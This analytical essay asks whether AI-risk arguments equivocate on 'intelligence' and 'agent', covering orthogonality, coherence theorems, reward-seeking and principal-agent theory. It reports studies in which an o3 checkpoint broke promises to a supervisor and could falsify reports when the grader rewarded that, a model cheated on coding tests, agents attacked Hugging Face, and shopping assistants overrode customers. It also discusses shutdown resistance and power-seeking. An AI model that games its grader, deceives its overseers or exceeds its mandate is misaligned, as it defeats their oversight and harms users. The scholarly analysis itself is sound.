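Most of the argument depends on the claim that the AI will rarely revise its final goals. Suppose an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

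Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and offers it a deal. The captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, and will otherwise destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The maximizer accepts because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes other cases of this kind. These cases refute a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in every environment, but not the weak version, that almost any combination is possible in some environment.

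In each case the machine gives up its goal because doing so serves that goal. Häggström therefore denies that reflection on goals is a separate kind of intelligence. He can think of no aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

Häggström answers the charge about arbitrary lines by separating two meanings of "accessible". The Go machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad without concluding that it is. More intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible because they are false, such as the conclusion that the moon is made of green cheese. He says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so it is false that killing people has negative utility.

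This step is weaker than the rest because it changes what "utility" means. Müller and Cannon were using the word in the old utilitarian sense of pleasure and pain, as they confirm in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online post about the paper. A very intelligent Go machine could understand that sense and agree that killing everyone has terrible utility. Häggström also gives a version of his case without the redefinition, and it works better. In that version, the machine can know that an act breaks the Ten Commandments or causes suffering and still not care.

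Häggström concedes that this reply would fail if three contested views about morality were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent AI would probably abandon paperclips for whatever morality requires. He admits his own argument is slightly circular on this point, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips.

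Even then, people might not be safe. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral AI might replace us with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, and argues that anyone who gives it a probability below one should still accept that there is some risk. That is a weak conclusion, but he also puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%, for reasons set out in an earlier book.

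### Understanding morality and caring about it

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis is about the relation between intelligence and goals, not between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligent AI might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Müller and Cannon show that it could reconsider its goal, but not that it would have any motive to change that goal.

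Critics and a co-author disagreed about this in the online discussion of the original paper. The co-author wrote that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis says an agent "cannot consider" whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A commenter replied that agents can consider whatever they like without being moved by it. Bostrom's wording supports the commenter, since it doesn't restrict what an intelligent agent can think about or believe.

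People do seem to change their final goals, so if an AI wouldn't, the difference needs explaining. Dung suggests that our most basic goals may be drives such as eating and breathing, which reflection rarely changes. Or people and AI systems may simply differ. Another commenter pointed out that people have general intelligence too, yet they pursue very different goals for years, from proving Fermat's Last Theorem to reaching nirvana. This suggests that reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same goals, although all human goals might still look similar from a machine's point of view.

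Dung also thinks that Häggström concedes too much. Moral internalism is the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. It has to account for amoralists, who can discuss ethics expertly but don't care about it. Internalists usually say that amoralists aren't making genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. As Dung remarks, "This is not comforting." Internalism affects how we should describe the machine, but doesn't guarantee that intelligence will make it care about morality.

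The combination Häggström worries about may not be very popular either. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% internalism. If these views were independent, about 27% would hold both. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Still, some people doubt the orthogonality thesis because they find realism persuasive. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a vastly intelligent being would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and its author is about 50% confident in the thesis.

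Some writers have treated evidence about moral understanding as evidence about goals. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on dilemmas from science fiction, interprets Bostrom's thesis to mean that ethics and common sense are independent of intelligence. It suggests that its data challenge the thesis, because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. This mistake confuses goals with abilities, not two senses of "intelligence". A model may be able to identify what a good robot would do without having the goal of doing it. The data could still be reassuring about a different danger, that a system with good goals will misunderstand its instructions.

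*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis for another reason. It argues that evolved intelligence is closely linked to values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for animals, but developers can train AI systems on almost any task, whether or not it helps the system survive. Even values that do help a system survive might not be good for us.

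### Would an AI keep its goals?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes a step that Häggström's argument needs. It argues that an agent isn't being irrational about means and ends if it abandons a goal, because it never fails to do what is needed for a goal that it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she hasn't failed by her own standards.

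A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but chooses not to take a step necessary to get one. This seems right if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to end up blue. It is less clear if it means only wanting to act in a certain way for as long as the desire lasts.

One of the paper's authors agreed that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, and described the paper's target as narrow. An AI that lets its goals drift isn't necessarily safer. Its new goals could be just as harmful as the old ones, and its developers would find them harder to predict.

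### The argument with one meaning throughout

Stoneham's test for equivocation is whether there is a single sense of the word that leaves every premise with support. For "intelligence" there are two candidates:

| | Instrumental intelligence in a wide range of environments | General intelligence, including moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity claim | AI may become far better than people at achieving its goals almost anywhere, and people couldn't control it | AI may come to exceed people at nearly every kind of thinking, and people couldn't control it |
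| Orthogonality thesis | An AI this good at achieving goals could have almost any final goal | An AI this good at thinking, including about ethics, could have almost any final goal |
| Premise that needs more support | The singularity claim | The orthogonality thesis |

The orthogonality thesis is easy to accept under the definition of intelligence in the left-hand column, because that definition doesn't specify which goals an agent has. Müller and Cannon doubt that purely instrumental intelligence would be dangerous, but their main example, AlphaGo, is narrow. Instrumental intelligence can also be general, as Legg and Hutter's measure shows. Calling it instrumental means only that it doesn't include reflecting on what is worth wanting, not that it is specialized.

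Müller and Cannon would reply that a machine with broad enough intelligence to think about its power supply can also reflect on its purpose. But if the machine acts on whatever helps it achieve its goal, the distinction between these two kinds of thought isn't arbitrary, because protecting the power supply helps it win at Go and giving up Go usually doesn't. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone well outside their assigned tasks, and taking a wider view didn't make them behave better.

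The argument still needs support for the claim that developers will build systems of this kind, with a lasting final goal that they pursue across very different situations. Häggström's paperclip maximizer has such a goal because he stipulates it. Müller and Cannon reasonably ask people who describe AI this way to explain how the description applies to the machines that companies are actually making. A coding agent whose goal ends with the task might be very capable without resembling the paperclip maximizer. People often fill this gap with the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes that claim and finds none of the leading defenses of it strong enough.

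In the right-hand column, the singularity claim requires more than before, but a system that exceeded people at nearly everything would presumably also be good at achieving its goals. The main difficulty is defending the orthogonality thesis, which requires showing that a system could reason excellently about morality without being motivated to act morally. Dung gives a good argument that it could.

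*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) suggests keeping these questions apart by using "intelligence" for pursuing goals and "wisdom" for governing them. As evidence that a system can gain one without the other, it notes that language models have become much more capable in three years but still flatter their users. In these terms, Müller and Cannon's question is whether enough intelligence would produce wisdom. People can disagree about that without misunderstanding each other.

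The standard argument therefore doesn't depend on an equivocation, although Müller and Cannon were right that its defenders define "intelligence" in more than one way. The argument lacks support for a premise whichever definition is used throughout, and changing definitions made this gap easier to overlook.

### From possible to likely

Even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, the argument has another gap. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a superintelligent AI *could* have harmful goals, which is compatible with very different levels of risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people build a superintelligent AI they can't control. The overall risk is 3% if such an AI has a 10% chance of having goals that lead to our extinction, but 0.003% if that chance is one in ten thousand.

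*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some people who worry about AI slide from "possible" to "likely", and blames the word "orthogonal", which many readers take as "uncorrelated". Its author polled readers about what the thesis implies. In one poll, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is at most an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and goals. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no logical relationship", but the results suggest that the name of the thesis confuses some of the people who use it.

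A more careful version of the argument doesn't need the slide. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the orthogonality thesis to show that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Together with reasons to think that many goals would lead an AI to seek power, this at least suggests that we shouldn't be extremely confident in advance that a new system is safe. The singularity claim can be weaker too. In the discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon confirmed that they had meant superintelligent AI would *definitely* be out of control, but accepted that the argument might not require this, since a serious chance of losing control could be enough.

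How likely harmful goals are depends partly on training. Dung argues that reinforcement learning already separates goals from ability, since developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward. Some video game programs have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. It is unknown whether training with such a wide choice of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

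In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, some kinds of extra training sharply reduced one model's misbehavior, presumably without making it much more or less intelligent. This supports the idea that good behavior doesn't come automatically with ability. It also shows that developers have some influence over what a capable system does, so they don't have to accept whatever goals it ends up with.

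## Arguments that carry "agent" from one field to another

Müller and Cannon objected that the standard argument for existential risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. The same question arises for "agent", because writers on AI risk have borrowed economists' theorems about rational choice, the reward formalism of reinforcement learning, and the theory of delegation. In each case, the conclusion uses "agent" in a different sense from the borrowed result.

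### From avoiding losses to pursuing goals

Suppose someone in San Jose would rather be in San Francisco, but prefers Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* takes this example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who points out that such a person will waste a lot of money on taxis. If each ride costs $20 and the traveler starts with $100, the day goes like this:

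| Ride | Money left |
|---|---|
| San Jose to San Francisco | $80 |
| San Francisco to Oakland | $60 |
| Oakland to San Jose | $40 |

The traveler thought each ride was worth the fare, but is now back in San Jose and $60 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. It wouldn't work on someone who ranked the three cities consistently.

Writers on AI safety have used examples like this to support a much broader argument:

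1. Unless a chooser acts as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to accept losses that it could have avoided.
2. Advanced AI systems won't accept such losses.
3. So advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.
4. Systems that maximize expected utility pursue goals, and so tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.
5. So advanced AI systems will do these things.

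Maximizing expected utility means giving each outcome a number, weighting each number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. The first three lines are about agents in the economic sense, choosers with consistent preferences, but line 4 is about agents that are goal-directed in the sense that worries safety researchers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the step from line 3 to line 4. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his argument before criticizing it. He argues that any behavior maximizes expected utility under some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can assign a utility of 1 to the creature doing exactly what it does in each situation, and 0 to it doing anything else. It then maximizes expected utility, although it gathers no resources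 and wouldn't resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

Even the money pump depends on an assumption about what people care about. As Grace notes, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they started. Nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted to see Paris. The taxi passenger might likewise enjoy the ride.

If "maximizes expected utility" means only that some utility function fits the behavior, the twitching creature is a counterexample to line 4. If it means pursuing outcomes in the world, the theorems don't support line 1. The argument as stated therefore fails Stoneham's test for equivocation, because no single meaning of the phrase leaves every premise supported.

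### Do the theorems support even the first line?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a separate objection, that no theorem establishes line 1. He goes through the results that people usually cite, including these:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | A chooser fits the expected-utility model if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any mention of avoidable losses |
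| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that are sure to lose overall | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being beaten by another policy if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to accept two of the axioms, which the theorem assumes |

The most important axiom here is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's example of a violation is a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

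This person might also seem vulnerable to a money pump. They start with the egg and a dollar, and trade both for the album, which they don't think is worse. Then they trade the album for the egg alone, which they don't think is worse than the album. They now have the egg they started with, but they have lost the dollar.

But their preferences didn't force them to make either trade. They can avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, they would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that this rule protects against every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the chooser to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming.

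In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. But Thornley points out that the arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness, so they don't apply to someone with preferential gaps.

This objection is about a missing premise, not a shift in the meaning of "agent". It is also partly about the term "coherence theorem", which Arbital uses loosely for results that connect some kind of consistency with avoiding some kind of loss. Dutch book arguments fit that description. Thornley's more important point is that nobody has proved the particular result that the argument about AI depends on. Even if he is right, an AI could still have dangerous goals, just as a collector who can't compare eggs with albums may still go to great lengths to get more eggs.

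"Incoherent" has another meaning in AI safety, which could cause further confusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes a paper that calls an AI system incoherent if its failures vary rather than consistently producing the same undesired outcome. Someone who took the same circular taxi trip every day would be coherent in this sense, but not in the sense the theorems require.

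### What defenders add

*A simple toy coherence theorem* answers Shah by assuming that the utility function depends only on the final state of the world. Suppose a robot can move between three rooms, A, B and C, at every step, but always stays where it starts. When it starts in A, it chooses A over B, and when it starts in B, it chooses B over A. Both choices can be best only if A and B are equally valuable, and the same reasoning applies to C. The robot therefore can't be maximizing the value of the final state, except in the trivial case where all three rooms are worth the same.

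This answers the claim that every behavior fits some interesting utility function. It also doesn't depend on trades or adversaries, so the objection that nobody will really try to money-pump an AI doesn't apply. But the post acknowledges that its model contains no uncertainty and the result disappears if the robot can also value what happens along the way.

The theorem doesn't show that the robot has made a mistake, either. If the robot has a preferential gap between every pair of rooms, staying put never leaves it in a room it considers worse than another. To predict anything about AI from the theorem, a defender has to add the premise that advanced systems will care about distant outcomes and be able to rank them.

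Grace's defense is that a twitching creature may be possible without being likely. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. Somebody could invent a utility function that these choices maximize. But if the assistant is actually trying to get its user a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change how it weighs those goals. Its developers have the same reason, and they may lose customers to a competitor whose assistant avoids the mistake.

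Grace expects such corrections to make systems less wasteful and so better at satisfying whatever preferences they already had. She doesn't claim that this makes goal-directed AI inevitable. People have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure to become consistent may be weak, and it may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

With these additions, the argument no longer equivocates, but it now rests mostly on claims about what developers will build and how training will shape it, which the theorems can't establish. One of these claims, that training will tend to remove habits that waste time and achieve nothing, is plausible for many current systems because developers often train them on results. For example, a coding model may get credit only when its program works. How far such training produces goals that last beyond the task is a question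 about training rather than rational choice.

### From maximizing reward to wanting it

Reinforcement learning offers what looks like a shorter route to the same conclusion:

1. A reinforcement learning agent has the goal of maximizing reward.
2. Developers trained this language model by reinforcement learning, so it is such an agent.
3. So this language model wants reward.

In line 1, "goal" is part of the problem's definition, and researchers use it as a standard for comparing policies, as in the can-collecting robot example. In line 3, it means something the model is trying to get.

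The AI researcher Alex Turner made this objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward changes an agent's habits of thought, and that the agent needn't know or care about the reward itself. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash and bins as it does this, so training strengthens the processes it uses to notice trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it. Pressing the button would change its future habits, but its training so far hasn't made it care about that.

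Some trained systems clearly do well without aiming at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program trained on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, so it earned its rewards during training without even aiming for the coin.

This shows that line 3 doesn't follow. However, Turner's argument doesn't rule out that a model could come to seek reward. A language model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning, and the model may be able to work out how its answers are scored. Researchers can test whether it acts on this information.

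### An experiment on what models think the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader so that the two kinds of model would behave differently.

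Simply telling a model what the grader wanted might not have worked, because it could recognize the statement as a test. Instead, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of artificial memos, articles and transcripts. In these, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses a style, the basic measure is:

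R(grader wants it, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants it, grader doesn't)

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preferences. Giving the parties opposite preferences matters because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat those as users' preferences too.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

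They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. Their tendency to favor one side in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

In another experiment, the disagreement was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse.

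| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise if grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any of the documents. Most of the change therefore came from models that started keeping their word after learning that the grader wanted honesty. Their honesty seems to have depended heavily on what they thought would be rewarded. The late version also showed a much larger difference than the early one in a second test, where it could falsify reports.

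These results support Turner's objection to the argument, but they also make the argument's conclusion more plausible for one model. Both versions of o3 were reinforcement learning agents by the textbook definition, and both had trained for reward. If meeting that definition were enough to show that a system wants reward, the two versions should not have differed so much.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The measure doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or want to avoid being modified so that it can pursue something else later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds further possibilities, such as a system that seeks a return on each action instead of reward over a whole training episode. The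 phrase "it wants reward" is too vague to let us predict what any of these systems would do when no grader is present.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Training can spread a trait that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes in a population. In its simplest form:

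change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative growth

Here, an answer's relative growth is how much more likely training makes it. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Remarks about the grader appear in 40% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so in 30% overall. If training raises the share of correct answers to 80% and changes nothing else, the remarks will appear in 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36% of answers. They become more common because they tend to accompany correct answers, even though nobody rewarded the remarks themselves. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched what happened in language models during training.

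The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

A simplified example shows why the variety of training environments could matter. In it, a model trains for 20 steps, divided equally among a number of environments. The model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Each step doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that environment. Each trick starts with a weight of 0.01, and reward-seeking starts at 0.000001.

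| Number of environments | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,500 | About 1 |
| 2 | About 10 | About 1 |
| 4 | 0.32 | About 1 |
| 10 | 0.04 | About 1 |

Reward-seeking grows by the same amount in every row, because all 20 steps strengthen it. The tricks grow less as the number of environments rises, because fewer steps strengthen each one. *Physics of RL* has a more carefully built toy model with a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

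The example leaves out an important alternative strategy, trying to do what the user wants, which also works in many environments as long as the graders reward it. Variety alone therefore doesn't favor reward-seeking over good intentions. When a grader makes mistakes, only the reward-seeking model will exploit them. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests sided with the grader much more than the original did. On one style of code, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

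The argument from the definition of a reinforcement learning agent is an equivocation, but its conclusion may still be true of some models because of their training, their graders and the information they have about both.

### Hanson and Christiano on delegation

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control as they hand over more decisions to AI. Training might make systems very good at raising whatever people can measure, such as reported profits, at the expense of what people actually want. It might also produce influence-seeking systems that behave well only as long as they need to.

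The economist Robin Hanson replied that this is a principal-agent problem, and that economists have studied such problems for decades. An agent that knows more than its principal can often earn an "agency rent", meaning a gain beyond what it needs to accept the job. Hanson saw nothing in the research to suggest that these rents become catastrophic as agents become more capable. The reply can be written as an argument:

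1. In economists' models, hiring a more capable agent doesn't lead to disaster for the principal.
2. Advanced AI systems will be people's agents.
3. So delegating to more capable AI systems won't lead to disaster for people.

In the earlier example of hidden effort, the landowner's $25,000 bonus for finding water left the driller with a surplus of $10,000, which is an agency rent. If the driller becomes more skilled and the survey takes half as much effort, a bonus of $12,500 is enough, so this argument holds. But it can fail if the driller's new skill is making a dry hole look like a successful well. If the owner doesn't know this and still offers $25,000, the driller will skip the survey and collect the bonus every time.

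| | Driller's surplus | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Survey takes half the effort | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Driller can secretly fake success | $25,000 | $15,000 |

In the last case, offering no bonus would have been better for the owner, bringing in $40,000 on average. The effect of more skill on the owner changes from help to harm between the two cases because only the original model assumes that the owner can check for water and knows everything the driller could do.

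A 2020 review led by Alexis Carlier, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found limits of this kind throughout the field. Economists' models rarely include a principal who is much less capable than the agent. They usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract and that the agent works because it is paid. Small changes in the assumptions often change the results. The review concluded that the research neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor reveals much about how likely it is.

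That seems right. An AI system that acts for someone can reasonably count as a delegated agent, so Hanson's argument doesn't quite equivocate. But line 1 summarizes models whose assumptions may not hold for advanced AI. Hanson's challenge to people who predict disaster is still useful. They would need to explain which assumption fails and why that would make things so much worse, and saying that the agent will be smarter isn't enough.

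### When the principal also shapes the agent

Employers have to deal with the preferences their employees already have, whereas AI developers have much more influence over what their systems try to do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) acknowledge this difference but argue that economists' work on contracts is still useful.

Their comparison rests on the fact that nobody can write a contract that covers everything. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete. But the two parties probably don't intend the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. A reward function has gaps for similar reasons:

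| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | The designers can't either |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Further engineering costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify some of the facts | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designers plan to revise the rewards later |

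When a contract between people has a gap, law and custom help fill it. A farmer and a buyer, for example, both know roughly what a court or a neighbor would consider fair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should try to build systems that can also draw on law and custom, instead of hoping to write a perfect reward function.

This argument applies to AI as well as to people because it requires only a gap between what the designers specified and what they meant. The agent need not have had preferences of its own. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also write that an AI's stated reward function establishes its goal. From this they infer that once training has begun, the designer and the system may have conflicting interests and so act strategically against each other. Turner's objection applies here. A flawed reward function might produce a system that pursues that reward,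 but it might also produce one with some other goal or no lasting goal.

LaCroix similarly treats an artificial agent's "values" as its objective function, which people program. On this view, an AI system, unlike a human agent, has no inherent conflict with its principal. This is true of the objective that developers write down, but the o3 experiments suggest that a trained model can still behave differently from how its developers wanted, even though they had the power to shape it.

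Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, identify other ways in which LLM agents differ from human agents. Principal-agent theory assumes that both sides agree to the relationship, but they think current LLM agents can't genuinely consent to it. These agents may also respond differently to two versions of the same request, which makes it hard to treat them as having stable preferences. A principal who wants to use incentives would first have to find out what, if anything, motivates the system.

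The assumptions of the economic model therefore fare differently:

| Assumption about a human agent | Does it hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|
| It had its own preferences before the principal arrived | Not for the developer, who helps to form them |
| It accepts the job because the pay beats its other options | Usually not |
| It knows or does things that the principal can't observe | Yes, and often to a greater extent |
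| Its instructions leave gaps | Yes |
| The principal understands the agent's options well enough to design good incentives | Less likely as systems become more capable |

Results that depend mainly on hidden information or incomplete instructions are the most likely to apply to language models. Results that depend on what pay the agent would accept, such as the exact size of the driller's bonus, have no obvious meaning for a language model, because rewards during training change the model rather than pay it.

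### A test with shopping assistants

Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson's *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) starts from the fact that the developer who trains a model is often not the person who uses it. A customer usually gets a model that is already trained, so for the customer its tendencies are as fixed as an employee's. Phelps and Ranson argue that a conflict between customer and model is therefore a true principal-agent problem, and that better training by the developer can't always remove it because different people want different things.

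Phelps and Ranson tested this by giving language models a simple online shopping task in which their priorities could conflict with the customer's. Assistants based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both sometimes overrode what the customer wanted. Economic theory suggests that an agent's behavior should depend on how much the principal can find out. GPT-3.5 responded in a fairly nuanced way to changes in what the customer knew, but the more advanced GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the priorities from its earlier training.

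The experiment shows that a customer can have a conflict of interest with an assistant even though a company designed the assistant's behavior. It gives less support to the rest of the economic model. GPT-4's rigidity looks more like following a rule than exploiting a customer's ignorance, and paying it more for obedience would make no sense. Both language models are several generations old, and the task was artificial, so the results can't show how often today's shopping assistants override their customers.

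OpenAI could respond to the conflict in the experiment by retraining the model to change its preferences, but the customer could only write clearer instructions, check the purchases or choose another assistant. People have much the same options when they hire a human agent, so the economic theory of delegation may describe the customer's position better than OpenAI's.

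## What the shared words do to literature searches

A shared word can mislead researchers before they have made any argument, because it affects which papers they find. Two measures describe how well a search works:

precision = relevant papers returned ÷ all papers returned

recall = relevant papers returned ÷ all relevant papers that exist

Jingles lower a search's precision because it also returns papers that use the word to mean something else, and jangles lower its recall because it misses papers that use another word for the same thing.

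### A search for "agent alignment"

Suppose a reviewer wants every paper on getting AI systems to act as their users intend, and a database holds 200 of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reviewer searches for papers that contain both "agent" and "alignment" and gets 1,000 results:

| What the papers are about | Number |
|---|---|
| AI systems acting as their users intend | 120 |
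| Contracts that align a manager's interests with the owners' | 300 |
| Simulated birds or robots that line up with their neighbors | 200 |
| Programs that match up their vocabularies before exchanging messages | 180 |
| Fit between a firm's strategy and its technology | 100 |
| Chemicals that line up the molecules in a liquid-crystal display | 100 |

The precision is 12% and the recall is 60%. The 80 relevant papers that the search missed use other terms, such as "value learning" or "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). The reviewer can then improve the search in stages:

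| Change to the search | Papers returned | Relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 60% |
| Keep only computer science | 440 | 110 | 25% | 55% |
| Exclude "flocking" and "ontology" | 250 | 100 | 40% | 50% |
| Add other names for the topic | 500 | 150 | 30% | 75% |
| Trace citations | 600 | 180 | 30% | 90% |

The field filter removes most of the papers on contracts, but it also loses ten relevant ones that the database files under economics or philosophy. The exclusions lose a few more, because a relevant paper may mention an ontology (a formal vocabulary). Adding other names to the search brings back papers that don't contain the original words.

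To trace citations, the reviewer checks the reference lists of the relevant papers and then looks for later papers that cite them. This works even when authors use different words for the same idea. But if two fields never cite each other, the reviewer will find papers only from the field they started in, so they need a starting paper from each.

The reviewer will notice low precision, since discarding the first search's 880 irrelevant abstracts takes about seven hours at 30 seconds each. Low recall is harder to notice, and a real reviewer can't calculate it because nobody has a list of all 200 relevant papers. They can only estimate it by collecting some relevant papers another way, perhaps by asking experts, and checking how many of them the search finds.

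### How published reviews search

Literature reviews of LLM agents already use most of these fixes. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) started with the papers in three earlier surveys, then searched the preprint server arXiv for "large language model" AND "agent" among papers tagged as software engineering. It kept only papers that introduced at least one multi-agent system, which left 106.

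Adding the phrase "large language model" to a search for "agent" excludes most papers about rational consumers or company managers. It also excludes nearly everything that multi-agent researchers wrote before language models existed. That suits a review of LLM systems, but reviewers can't use such a search to find out whether older work had already solved the same design problems.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) searched for papers by keyword and by tracing citations in both directions. It left out papers that use several calls to a language model but don't study how the agents interact, and included ten foundational works from older research on multi-agent reinforcement learning.

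*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) covers three research communities that publish in different places. Partly for that reason, Petrova and colleagues traced citations from each community's best-known works, including Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 paper, rather than attempt an exhaustive keyword search.

They also counted how often computer science papers used each community's vocabulary. This table includes the Semantic Web, a plan to label online data so that programs could interpret it.

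| Community | Main search phrase | Peak per 100,000 computer science papers | Range of peaks across all phrases tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent systems | "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 43.6 (2003) | 29.2 to 43.6 |
| Semantic Web | "semantic web service" | 142.5 (2008) | 84.9 to 161.8 |
| LLM agents | "agentic AI" | 806.6 (January to May 2026) | 679.7 to 1,444.0 |

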